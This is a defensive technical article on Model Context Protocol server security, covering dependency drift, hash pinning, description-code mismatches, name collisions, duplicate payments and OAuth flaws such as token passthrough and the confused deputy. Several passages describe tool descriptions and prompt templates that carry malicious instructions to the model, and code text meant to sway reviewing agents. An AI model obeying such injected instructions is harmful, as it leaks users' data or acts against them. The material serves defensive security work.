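Naming an exact version of a server in its configuration may not prevent the server from changing, as Corelight, a network security company, found in its own lab. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reports that one server on an administrator's machine went through 15 sets of dependencies in five weeks, although its configuration named a single release and nobody had changed it. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

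The cause was that the assistant started its servers with `uvx`, which fetches a Python package and runs it in one step. The configuration fixed the server's version, but the author had declared its dependencies more loosely, and `uvx` ignored the project's lock file, which listed their exact versions. Each time `uvx` rebuilt the server's environment, it therefore fetched whatever versions the Python Package Index offered that day. The rebuilds were easy to overlook because most launches reused a stored copy. For one server, the store held 19 builds of the same release.

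Each time a server is rebuilt, it may install a malicious release that is online only briefly. Suppose a server is rebuilt every 48 hours, and one of its dependencies carries a backdoor for three hours, as LiteLLM did. The chance that a rebuild falls within those three hours is 3/48, or about 6%. If a company runs 20 such servers on independent schedules, the chance that at least one installs the backdoor is 1 − (45/48)²⁰, or a little over 70%. Rare, short attacks therefore still deserve attention, although these numbers are illustrative and assume that all 20 servers depend on the affected package.

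The potential damage on Corelight's workstation was large because any code that got into a dependency would have run with the MCP servers' access. In one week, those servers connected more than 1,600 times to the firewall and ten other management systems. Corelight's report does not describe any of the changes it found as an attack, but dependency drift can cause problems without one. Nawrocki and Dressler (2025) discuss a server for Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, that needed a repair after `uvx` automatically updated its dependencies. The repair made the server require exactly version 1.12.3 of the MCP library instead of accepting that version or any later one.

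Corelight then froze five servers by fixing each one to a particular commit (a recorded state of the source code), installing it once from a lock file, starting it directly and switching off update checks. Over two weeks the five servers started 457 times, and the list of installed packages matched the original every time. This was expected, since a program that never contacts the package store can't fetch a new package. The result confirms that the freeze worked, though a matching package list doesn't prove that every file was unaltered.

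Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendor catalogues. The recommended installation for 23 of them fetched dependencies from a public store at every launch, installation or image build. The sample is small and Corelight chose it, so the share may not apply to MCP servers in general.

### Pinning a tool definition by its hash

Freezing an installation doesn't help with a server on somebody else's machine. What the client can always check is the tool definition, because the server has to send it. Hash pinning uses this:

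1. When the user approves a server, the host takes each tool's name, description and input schema and writes them as one text in a fixed order, so that identical definitions always produce identical text.
2. The host computes a hash of the text, *h* = SHA-256(*text*), and stores it with the approval. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.
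3. Every time the server sends its list of tools, the host computes a new hash *h′* for each definition before the model reads anything.
4. If *h′* = *h*, the host passes the definition on. If the two differ, or the tool is new and has no stored hash, the host withholds the tool, shows the user the old and new text, and asks again.

The check has to come before the model reads the list. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the description itself caused the harm, so a warning that appeared after the model had read it might have been too late.

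The mcpseal program, available on PyPI, hashes every tool, sends the client's traffic through a proxy and can display the old and new descriptions side by side. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* describes a wrapper that accepts a server's configuration on first use and then requires manual approval for updates. Both trust whatever the server first presented.

The table shows the effect of hash pinning and a frozen installation on each of the four kinds of change. A frozen installation has fixed code and dependencies and runs on a machine that the user controls.

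| What changes | Hash of the definition | Frozen local installation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | Detects it at the next listing | Prevents a new release from changing it, but not a program written to change it while running |
| Code of a local server | Misses it | Prevents it |
| Dependencies of a local server | Misses it | Prevents it |
| Code or dependencies of a remote server | Misses it | Doesn't apply |
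| Content that a tool returns | Misses it | Misses it |

Hash pinning would have detected the switch in the trivia tool's description and the altered tool descriptions from productivity-suite. But productivity-suite also returned malicious instructions through MCP's prompt templates, which a host that hashes only tool definitions wouldn't check. The line of code that copied email in postmark-mcp required no change to any definition, so the hashes could still have matched.

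The most serious gap is that the operator of a remote server can replace its code between two calls and keep sending the same tool definition. The server could report a hash of its code, but the client could not independently verify it. For sensitive data, the NSA recommends running a local copy of the server where possible, which at least lets the user keep the code from changing.

Step 4 also depends on somebody reading the difference. If honest developers edit their tool descriptions often, users will see many harmless warnings, and the evidence on approval prompts suggests they will click through most of them. Fogel recommends that clients require renewed approval before a changed tool can influence sensitive actions. A company could go further and send each changed definition to an administrator while the unchanged tools keep working. This would cause some delay, but far fewer people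 would see the prompt, and they would have time to read it.

### What a cached tool list hides

The July 2026 revision of MCP lets a server attach a lifetime to its tool list. Until the lifetime runs out, a client can reuse its copy instead of fetching the list again. The lifetime also affects when a hash check can detect a change.

Suppose a client fetches the tool list at 9:00 with a lifetime of one hour, and the operator changes both a tool's code and its definition at 9:10. A client that relies on its cached copy can't detect the new definition until 10:00. The model doesn't see the new description before then either, so a malicious description does no harm until that time. But the new code takes effect at once, so for 50 minutes the agent may call a tool whose behavior has changed while the model and the user still rely on the old description.

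Some servers can notify clients that their tool list has changed, and the productivity-suite server advertised this ability. A notification can prompt an earlier refresh, but a server can hide a change by not sending one. The server also sets the list's lifetime. To guard against drift, a host could refresh the list before any destructive call, whatever lifetime the server suggested, although a fresh list still wouldn't reveal a change in a tool's code if its description stayed the same.

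### What lock files, signatures and attestation prove

Developers usually declare a dependency as a range of versions. Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* gives the example of a Python project that accepts any 8.0 release of a package from 8.0.1 upwards. A lock file records the exact version the developer ended up with for every dependency, direct or indirect. Some lock files also record a hash of each package's contents.

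The hash proves that the package is the same one the developer locked, but not that it is safe. A developer who created a lock file during the three hours when LiteLLM was backdoored could have locked the backdoored version. The installer also has to use the lock file, which Corelight's launcher didn't.

A publisher can sign a tool definition with a private key, and anybody with the matching public key can then confirm that the keyholder signed that exact text. The NSA recommends adding such signatures, along with expiry times, to MCP messages. A signature would reveal tampering on the way to the client, but a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious update as easily as a clean one. If postmark-mcp's publisher had signed its releases, the malicious version would presumably have had a valid signature too.

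Stolen accounts create a similar problem. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes malicious versions of a memory system for AI agents. Some of them came from an account that had previously published genuine releases. The project's normal automated build hadn't produced those versions, so a rule that accepted only signed output from that build would probably have stopped them. Such a rule isn't a complete defence, though. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* describes a series of attacks in which malicious releases eventually carried valid provenance, the record of where a package came from.

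*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a scheme that moves the check to the moment a server connects. The server publishes a short signed document that states its identity, its publisher and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. Before any tool call, the host checks the signature against a list of keys it already trusts, and checks that the key's owner is authorized to vouch for that level of sensitivity. The host also keeps its own list of permitted tools for each server and refuses all others, so a newly added tool can't run merely because the server advertises it.

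The document can list the web hosts the server may run on. If a server moved to a different host, as 370 did in the registry census, the host application would refuse the connection until a trusted signer issued a new document. But the document does not contain the tool definitions or a hash of the code. The trivia tool would still pass after its switch because its name stayed the same.

Metere says the guarantee holds only at the moment of admission, so a separate monitor has to watch for changes afterwards. The scheme still helps the monitor by giving it a verified identity to attach its stored definitions to, without which an impostor could present its own definitions as the original ones. Metere, whose company ships the system, reports that it refused all 27,025 disallowed tool names and 14,378 forged documents that a language model produced. This result follows almost directly from the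 design, because the host compares names exactly and the model had no signing key. None of these attacks involved an admitted server that later changed.

### Frozen code gets old

Freezing a server at one version also preserves that version's flaws. Help Net Security reports that when Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages were security-sensitive. The abandoned servers that coding agents keep installing are a more extreme example, because their code doesn't change at all. Researchers found four high-severity flaws in these servers, including the Puppeteer flaw, according to Help Net Security. None of the four is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so a team that updates only when its scanner finds a catalogued flaw would miss them.

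Somebody therefore has to review a frozen server and update it deliberately. James Lagermann, who ran Corelight's test, runs a nightly vulnerability check on the servers he maintains and updates any affected server the next morning. Docker pins servers in its MCP catalogue to particular commits. AI agents review each proposed update, and a person makes the final decision. Docker acknowledges that text hidden in the code could manipulate the reviewing agents.

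How soon to install an update depends on what it is for. If a new release fixes a known flaw, waiting leaves the server exposed. For a routine release, waiting a few days does little harm and would have avoided the LiteLLM backdoor. A delay that short wouldn't help against malicious code that goes unnoticed for weeks.

### How often malicious servers start out clean

These defences against drift compare a server with an earlier state, which helps only if that state was safe. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OX Security's *Plug and Pray* study analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, covering two package stores, MCP servers and agent skills (files that teach an agent how to do a task). The study found that 82% "were malicious in their first observed version", which left no clean version to compare against.

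The 82% is almost certainly a share of the components that OX Security had already identified as suspicious or malicious. It can't be a share of everything OX Security analysed, because that would mean about 445,000 malicious components. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the denominator. The sentence follows two figures about MCP servers, so it may cover only flagged MCP servers, or flagged components of all four kinds. Either way, the figure doesn't measure the chance that an installed server is malicious. For comparison, Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers in the public registry for openly malicious tool descriptions and found none, although the search could have missed disguised ones.

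Some servers that were malicious when "first observed" may also have changed after users approved them. If the observations began in July, a package that turned malicious in June would count as malicious from the start. The productivity-suite server would probably count too, because its code was malicious from the first version, even though its users would have seen harmless definitions that changed later. Hash pinning could therefore still help with some of the 82%.

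The figure also counts components rather than victims. An attacker can publish many malicious packages that hardly anyone installs, while a package that starts out clean has time to gain users. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes cloned skills that were harmless until they had a substantial number of downloads, when the attackers added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills was installed more than 1.7 million times, including repeat installs by the same people.

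If the 82% is roughly right for flagged components, checking servers before approval would stop more malicious ones than watching them afterwards. It might not prevent more harm, because the servers that turn malicious later may have far more users. A company with limited time should probably inspect a new server's code first, then freeze the servers it can run locally and pin the definitions of those it can't. Inspection may be impossible for a remote server. OX Security found that 67% of servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody outside could verify the code, though there is the same uncertainty about which servers this figure describes.

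## When servers and clients interpret the same thing differently

A server that never changes can still mislead the people and programs that use it. Its description may have been wrong on the day somebody approved it, and comparing today's version with last month's won't reveal that. Inconsistency, unlike drift, is a difference between two accounts of the same thing at one moment, and it takes four forms:

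- A tool's description doesn't match its code.
- Two servers offer a tool with the same name, and the host may send a call to the wrong one.
- Two components read one message differently, so one checks a harmless request while the other carries out a harmful one.
- A client repeats a call after losing the reply, and the server carries it out twice.

All four can happen without an attacker, although an attacker can exploit them.

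### Variation in the model

The NSA lists both differences between MCP implementations and the variability of the model itself under "inconsistent behaviors". In its example of a travel assistant, one agent may connect a request to an earlier email about a vacation, while another treats it as a new query. An attacker who can influence the earlier context may be able to steer the agent towards an unsafe result.

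A developer can correct a wrong description or add a missing check, and a test can confirm that the correction works. Testing a model's choice of tool gives only a failure rate, because the model may choose the right tool 99 times and the wrong one the next time. The practical remedy is to limit what a wrong choice can do, for example with narrow permissions or a confirmation before an irreversible step. The protocol can also remove a little of the variation. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that servers list their tools in the same order each time, mainly to help caching, which also means the model receives the same text.

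### Descriptions that don't match the code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often a tool's description is wrong about its code. They write Φ for what a tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed).

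A tool's description is inconsistent with its behavior if it claims a function the tool lacks or omits one it has. Effects count as inconsistencies only when the description omits them. For example, a tool described as "search local files by name" is inconsistent if it can't search files, or if it searches them correctly but also uploads the query to a remote server.

The sample contained 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. For each tool, the researchers' program collected the description, the main function and the helper functions it called, up to three levels down. It then asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and code were consistent and, separately, whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, the program used a further prompt to weigh the two arguments. Asking both questions was useful because the wording had a large effect on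 the results. On real tools that the researchers had labelled by hand, the consistency question alone found only 47% of the mismatches. The inconsistency question found all of them, but about one in five of the tools it flagged had no mismatch.

The program found 1,907 inconsistent tools. That is 9.93% of the whole sample, or 11.20% of the 17,030 tools that had a description to check. At least one inconsistent tool appeared in 35% of the servers. These are some of the cases:

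| Description | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Gives local weather forecasts | Looks up currency exchange rates |
| Submits an order to an exchange after the user explicitly approves | Submits the order without asking |
| Runs database queries "safely" on salary data | Runs any query and saves the changes |
| Converts a local PDF file to text | Uploads the file to an outside service |
| Repeats a message | Adds a secret key to the reply |

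The most common problem, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that claimed something the code couldn't do. Many of these tools would just fail at the user's task. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, which is about 470 tools, or a little under 3% of those with descriptions. This smaller figure is probably closer to the security risk, but it is an imperfect measure because overclaiming can also be dangerous. The exchange tool's description includes an approval step that doesn't exist, which makes it one of the most dangerous cases in the table. A user who believes the tool will ask before trading has good reason to let the agent call it freely.

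To measure accuracy, the researchers labelled 200 tools the program had passed and 200 it had flagged. They found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches, which gives a precision of 96.00% (the share of alarms that were correct) and a recall of 97.46% (the share of real mismatches that the program found). The precision should hold for the full set, but the recall probably doesn't, because about half of this sample was inconsistent, compared with roughly a tenth of all tools. If the program wrongly passed 5 in every 200, it missed mismatches in about 380 of the 15,123 tools it passed. It correctly flagged about 1,830, so its recall on the full set would be nearer 83%, and about 13% of described tools would be inconsistent. This estimate is based on only five errors, but the published rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

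Ordinary security scanners are a poor substitute for this check. Of the 197 real mismatches in the labelled sample, Agent Scan, which is designed for agents and MCP servers, raised an alarm for 50, and Semgrep for 5. Both scanners look for other problems, so a clean scan is little evidence that a description is true.

Shi and colleagues want registries to check consistency before listing a server. That could be efficient, since 183 servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches. But like other code reviews by a model, the check can't cover remote servers with unpublished code, and text hidden in the code could mislead the model.

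### Two tools called `search`

Suppose a lawyer's assistant uses two servers. One, `contracts`, searches the firm's private files, and the other, `webfind`, is a public search engine. Both offer a tool called `search`. The host keeps a table that maps each tool name to a server:

1. The host loads `contracts` and records `search → contracts`.
2. It loads `webfind` and overwrites the entry with `search → webfind`.
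3. The lawyer asks for the draft of a confidential merger agreement. The model reads the two descriptions, picks the one for private files and produces a call to `search`.
4. The host looks up `search` and sends the name of the merger to a public search engine.

If the host had kept the earlier entry instead, this request would have worked, but the lawyer's web searches would have gone to the private files. The result depends on the order in which the host loads the servers, which may vary if one sometimes starts more slowly. The lawyer could easily approve the call, because a prompt that shows only `search` and the query would look the same whichever server received the call.

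MCP lets two servers offer tools with the same name, because tool names need to be unique only within one server. It recommends that clients combining several servers add a prefix, as in `contracts.search` and `webfind.search`. The prefix should come from the host's own configuration, because a server's self-reported name may not be unique and a malicious server could also call itself `contracts`. The host should store any "always allow" choice under the prefixed name, or permission for one `search` may cover the other. Prefixes ensure that a call reaches the tool the model chose, but the model may still choose the wrong one.

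The NSA describes a more serious version of this problem. Some programs that coordinate agents automatically look up tool names in public registries or among local modules, and attackers have used colliding names to make these programs load malicious code. The agency says clients often can't specify a unique identifier or a strict rule for resolving names. A safer host would refuse an ambiguous name and ask the user, though this is less convenient than trying the next source on its list.

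### A header that names one tool and a body that names another

Because the July 2026 revision repeats the tool's name in a header, the two copies can disagree. Suppose a company's gateway allows `read_file` and blocks `delete_file`, and this request arrives:

```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_file

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "accounts.xlsx"}}}
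```

The gateway reads only the header, finds `read_file`, lets the request through and logs a read. A server that acts on the body without checking the header deletes the accounts. A server that follows the July revision first compares the two names, then rejects the request with HTTP status 400 and a `HeaderMismatch` error.

A normal client copies the header from the body, so a confused model or an injected instruction wouldn't produce this request. An attacker would have to control the client or contact the gateway directly. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal for the headers, such an attacker could evade a security policy, get around a rate limit by using another customer's identifier, or send a request to a less secure region.

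The rule applies to every component that reads the body. A gateway that reads only headers can't apply it, so it relies on the server behind it to do so. Under the older revisions, the `Mcp-Name` header isn't required and servers don't have to compare anything. Model Context Protocol therefore advises gateways that enforce policy from headers to check the protocol version and reject requests that use an older one.

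That advice helps, but the client also writes the version header, so an attacker can set it to `2026-07-28` and send the request to a server that supports only an older revision. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) warns that such a server may reject the request, not respond, or process it under the old rules. In the last case, nothing has compared the header with the body. An operator therefore has to know how each server behaves, and can find out by sending it a harmless request with mismatched names in the header and body.

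Encoding can cause a similar problem even when the header and body agree. Clients use base64 to encode tool names that contain unusual characters, and gateways that inspect the names must decode them first. If a gateway that blocks listed tools skips that step, it may not recognise an encoded `delete_file`, while the server decodes the name, confirms that it matches the body and deletes the file. A gateway that allows only listed tools would refuse the encoded name, which is a good reason to prefer this approach.

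A match between the two places doesn't show that the user is allowed to make the request, either. A client can put another customer's identifier in both places, so the server still has to check the identifier against the signed-in user's permissions.

### A payment that goes out twice

An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same result as carrying it out once. Reading a bank balance is idempotent, but paying a bill usually isn't:

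1. The client sends request 7, which asks the server to pay €400 for invoice 118.
2. The server makes the payment.
3. The connection breaks before the reply arrives.
4. The client can't tell whether the payment went through, so it sends the same instruction as request 8.
5. The server treats request 8 as new and pays another €400.

The July revision makes step 4 more likely to matter. Clients could previously resume a broken stream of replies, but Model Context Protocol removed this feature. A client must now resend the call under a new request ID, so the server can't use that ID to recognise a duplicate. The server should treat a closed stream as a cancellation and stop work as soon as practical, but the money may already have left the account.

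A unique operation key solves the problem if both sides use it. In slides for an MCP developers' conference, Munjal works through a refund whose reply is lost. The caller creates the key before the first attempt and reuses it for every retry. The server looks up the key before acting. If it finds the key, it returns the stored result without repeating the operation. In the example above, requests 7 and 8 would carry the same key, so the server would answer request 8 with the receipt for the original payment.

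The server has to save the key and the payment together, as Munjal advises. If it pays first and crashes before saving the key, a retry pays again. If it saves the key as complete and crashes before paying, a retry reports success for a payment that never happened. When an outside bank makes the payment, the server can't include that step in its own database transaction, so it has to pass the key to the bank, and the bank has to check it too. AWS's guidance for agents, *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, includes passing keys through multi-step workflows.

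*Idempotency*, the payments company Ripple's documentation of its own interface, covers two more cases. If a duplicate arrives while the original is still running, the server tells the client to try again later. If a request reuses a key with different contents, such as a new amount, the server refuses it. But the key is optional, and each call without one executes separately.

As tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* (2026) argues, the key should be managed by the tool wrapper, the ordinary code between the model's decision and the call, because it runs the same way every time, unlike the language model. But a key won't prevent duplicate payments if the wrapper generates a random one for each call. MCP encourages clients to show tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself, and a model that receives a timeout may decide to pay the invoice again. The wrapper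 would give this new call a new key, and the server would pay twice.

AWS recommends computing the key from the operation's inputs, so the same operation always produces the same key. That would catch the model's second attempt, but it could also block a legitimate payment if a user wants to send €20 to the same person twice. A key based on the invoice number avoids both problems, because only attempts to pay the same invoice share a key.

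MCP has no standard field for such a key. MarlzRana (2026) proposed one in March in *wip*, a draft change to one of the official libraries. A maintainer closed the draft the same day because the library couldn't add a field before the specification did, and nobody had yet filed a formal proposal. The July revision's list of changes doesn't include one either. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposed a general header for web requests, which wouldn't help local servers that use stdio. For now, server developers have to define their own argument, and client developers have to know about it.

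The NSA assigns responsibility for idempotency to the client and warns that developers may overlook it. The server shares that responsibility, because a client that reuses an idempotency key correctly can still pay twice if the server ignores the key. A tool's annotations can mark it as idempotent, but clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. A careful host would therefore retry reads automatically, but if the reply from a payment tool with no key is lost, it would check the account before trying again.

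Under the July revision, a client also repeats a call when the tool asks the user a question partway through, because the client sends the answer with the repeated call. A tool that charges a card and then asks for a delivery address could charge the card again when the answer arrives, so developers should put every question before the first irreversible step.

### How closely software follows the specification

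These rules help only if developers implement them. MCP has a conformance suite, a set of tests that checks whether software follows the specification, and uses it to score its official libraries. According to MCP's release candidate announcement, a proposed change to the standard can no longer become final until the suite contains a matching test. The announcement gives no pass rates, so it doesn't show that most software passes. Testing messages also can't establish whether a tool's description is true, so the tool that runs any query "safely" on salary data could pass.

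Two fault reports provide some evidence about particular libraries, but not about how common such faults are. In June 2026, he-yufeng (2026) was working on a fix for the Go library, whose server accepted an opening handshake with one protocol version in the header and another in the body. This fault concerned the old handshake, but it is the same kind of disagreement. On 30 May, vidigoat (2026) reported that the Python client didn't yet send the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers. That was two months before the final specification, during the period set aside for updating libraries, so it is little evidence about the finished software.

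Different protocol versions are likely to remain in use together for some time. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions* lists five revisions that the official Ruby library supports, four of which use the old handshake. pgEdge's *MCP Specification Compliance* describes a server that supports both the original 2024 revision and the July 2026 revision.

Even small differences between drafts can matter. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the code for a header mismatch changed from -32001 to -32020. If a server still uses the old code when it refuses a mismatched request, a client that supports both designs may not recognise the error. Under the July rules, the client should then assume that the server is an old one and fall back to the handshake. If the server also accepts the handshake, the client's next attempt could succeed under rules that require no comparison.

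### Strict conformance or compatibility

There is a good case for accepting older clients. An old client can't upgrade itself, so it fails to connect to a server that supports only the July revision. Model Context Protocol notes that the error message may be the only explanation the client can show its user.

But a server that accepts both designs lets the client choose which rules apply, and an attacker would choose the older ones. The risk depends on whether anything besides the server makes decisions about the call. If only the server interprets the call, supporting the old revision doesn't create a disagreement between header and body. If a gateway enforces rules based on the headers, every old client it admits could bypass those rules.

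A company that needs both could give old clients a separate address, where the gateway reads the whole body and allows only read-only tools. This takes more processing and some extra administration, but it keeps old clients working while the company updates them. Tools that delete files or move money should require the July revision and a server that has been shown to refuse mismatched requests.

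## Who a token is for: missing, misdirected and over-broad credentials

A request can name the same tool in its header and its body and still come from somebody who has no right to make it. Before a server acts on a call, it has to know four things:

- who issued the caller's token;
- which server the token is for;
- on whose behalf the caller is acting;
- which permissions that person granted.

A token for a calendar server might hold the answers in this form:

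```
{"iss": "https://login.example",
 "aud": "https://calendar.example",
 "sub": "priya",
 "scope": "events:read"}
```

The token's fields are the issuer, the audience, the subject (here the user) and the scope. The issuer signs the token, so the MCP server can detect any alteration. Some authorization servers instead issue tokens that look like random characters, and the MCP server must request the same information from the authorization server. Many MCP servers do none of these checks because they don't require a credential.

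### Servers that ask for no credential

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the best-documented count in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for text typical of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one an MCP handshake and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that one was not an MCP server.

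| What the server asks for | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth sign-in | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Leaving a server open can be reasonable, since a public weather service, for example, has little to protect. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations without obvious sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, which let anybody query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. They don't give the sample size, so the case can't show how common such leaks are. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* suggests that they arise because developers generally intend these servers for their own machine or a trusted network, and the protocol doesn't force them to add a login before moving one to a public address.

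*MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives a newer, higher figure. On 30 November 2026, 4,664 of 8,774 hosted servers (53%) in the AllMCPs directory returned their full tool list to a request without a credential, according to data supplied by the directory. The rise from 41% to 53% is not good evidence that the problem got worse, because the two samples differ. Search engines pick up forgotten test machines, while a directory lists servers that people want others to find, and more of those may be public on purpose. Neither sample includes servers inside company networks.

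A server may also publish its tool list but require a credential for each call, so 53% is closer to an upper limit on the share of servers whose tools anyone can use. TheVibeish's *518 MCP Servers Scanned* recommends protecting the list as strictly as the calls, because an attacker can use an open list to find targets. Roughly 40% to 50% of the public remote servers in these samples seem to show their tools to anyone. The share that would let a stranger do real harm is probably much smaller, but nobody has measured it.

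*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth, but that measure also counts servers that require an API key instead. Counted the same way, Zhou and colleagues' figure would be about 70% instead of 41%. *Exposed by Design* also found that 41.6% of the servers it had confirmed disappeared within three days, so any such count goes out of date quickly.

### The authorization flow, check by check

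Suppose an employee named Priya connects a chat assistant to her company's calendar server, which does require a sign-in. Model Context Protocol specifies what each stage of the OAuth exchange must establish:

1. **Discovery.** The calendar server's first refusal points the client to a short document that names the authorization server. The client then fetches that authorization server's own metadata, which lists the web addresses for signing in and for exchanging codes, and records the issuer's name.
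2. **Client identification.** The client has to show the authorization server which application it is. In the preferred method, the client's ID is a web address, and the authorization server fetches a description of the application from it, including the addresses to which it may return the user's browser. In an older method, dynamic client registration, any program can register itself on the spot. The July 2026 revision keeps this method only for compatibility. An operator can also register a client in advance.
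3. **User consent.** The sign-in request in Priya's browser contains the client's ID, a return address, the scopes it wants and a `resource` parameter with the calendar server's address.
4. **Code exchange.** The client repeats the `resource` parameter when it trades the code for a token.
5. **Token use.** The calendar server checks the token on every request.

A technique called PKCE stops anyone who intercepts the code in step 4 from redeeming it. Before step 3, the client picks a random secret *v* and sends only its hash, *c* = SHA-256(*v*), with the sign-in request. In step 4, the client reveals *v* to the authorization server, which issues a token only if SHA-256(*v*) = *c*.

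| Question | Check that answers it |
|---|---|
| Who issued the token? | The client verifies the issuer during discovery and again when the code comes back. The MCP server accepts tokens only from its own authorization server. |
| For which server? | The client names the server in `resource`, and the server looks for its own address in the token's audience. |
| On whose behalf? | The authorization server signs the user in and asks for consent to this particular client. |
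| With which permissions? | The MCP server compares the token's scope with what the call needs. |

Signing users in correctly is not enough if the server doesn't check who sends later requests. OSV's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) records that, before version 1.27.2, MCP's official Python library answered requests in an existing session without verifying which signed-in user had sent them. Anyone with a valid login could presumably have used another person's session after learning its identifier.

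### A calendar token at the mail server

Priya's company also runs a mail server, which trusts the same authorization server. An attacker takes over the calendar server. Every client sends that server a token, so the attacker soon has Priya's and presents it to the mail server. The token is genuine and hasn't expired, so if the mail server checks nothing else, it gives the attacker access to her mailbox. A scope check might stop this, but not if both servers use a general scope such as `read`.

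The audience check stops the mail server from accepting the calendar token, whatever the scope is called. Priya's client put `https://calendar.example` in the `resource` parameter, and the authorization server wrote that address into the token as its audience. The mail server compares the audience with its own address and, because they differ, refuses the request with status 401. The `resource` parameter gives no protection here unless the mail server makes this comparison.

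Some authorization servers don't support the parameter. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to send it anyway, and MCP servers to reject any token they can't confirm was meant for them. A developer whose authorization server ignores the parameter therefore needs another way to tell calendar tokens from mail tokens. Skipping the check would be easier, and users would notice no difference until somebody misused a token.

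Suppose nobody has taken over the calendar server, but it has to reserve meeting rooms through a separate booking service. The easiest way is to forward the token that Priya's client sent, a practice called token passthrough. If the booking service accepts the token, its log records that Priya's assistant reserved the room, although the request came from the calendar server. If a bug in the calendar server reserves 200 rooms, the company's investigators will start with the assistant and may cut off the wrong program. The booking service also has to accept tokens with the calendar server's address in them, so anybody who steals one can reserve rooms.

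The Model Context Protocol forbids passthrough. The calendar server must act as a client of the booking service and obtain a separate token from that service's authorization server. The new token has the booking service as its audience and identifies the calendar server as the client. The log is then accurate, and the company can withdraw the calendar server's access without disconnecting the assistant. Priya may have to approve a second connection, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

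### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority for the outsider's benefit. The mail server that accepted a calendar token is one example. In MCP, the term usually refers to an attack on servers that hold their own access to another company's service. Giving a server its own access is the remedy for passthrough, so fixing passthrough can expose the server to this attack if the developer isn't careful.

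Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* traces the problem to how developers build these servers in practice. The server acts as an authorization server towards its many MCP clients, but towards the other company it acts as a single client with one fixed ID. Suppose the calendar server works this way with an outside calendar provider. Model Context Protocol describes the legitimate sign-in and the attack, which would run like this:

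1. Priya connects her assistant and approves the calendar server at the provider. The provider stores a cookie in her browser.
2. The attacker registers a program of his own as a client of the calendar server, with a return address that he controls.
3. He sends Priya a link that starts a sign-in for his program.
4. Priya clicks. The provider recognises the calendar server's ID and the cookie, skips its consent page and returns a code to the calendar server.
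5. The calendar server issues a code of its own and sends Priya's browser to the attacker's address with it.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and can use Priya's calendar.

PKCE doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker's program started the sign-in and has its own secret. The audience check doesn't prevent it either, because the token is for the calendar server. The attack works because the calendar server treats Priya's approval of her assistant as approval of the attacker's program. MCP therefore requires such servers to record consent for each client separately.

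Obsidian Security found one-click account takeovers in remote servers run by several well-known organisations. FastMCP, a popular framework for building MCP servers, has had the problem at least twice. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) lists a confused deputy flaw from October 2025, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) lists another from March 2026. In the second, FastMCP didn't properly verify the user's consent when GitHub returned a code. GitHub skips its own consent page for applications the user has approved before. Developers who know about this attack and build a defence can therefore still leave a gap.

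Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the servers. These results are less serious than they sound. To allow automated testing, the researchers kept only servers that offered dynamic registration, and they excluded 316 because of strict enterprise access controls, which may well have been better protected. The registration flaws also include letting an anonymous program register any return address, which is only step 2 of the attack. The researchers didn't access real users' data, so they didn't establish how many accounts an attacker could have taken over. However, they obtained nine entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and 81 of the 119 servers connected onward to another service, which this attack requires.

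### Mix-up attacks and the issuer check

An ordinary web application typically deals with a few sign-in services that its developers chose in advance. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* points out that an MCP host application instead talks to many servers, each of which may use a different authorization server that the client discovers at runtime. An attacker can exploit the resulting confusion without breaking any encryption.

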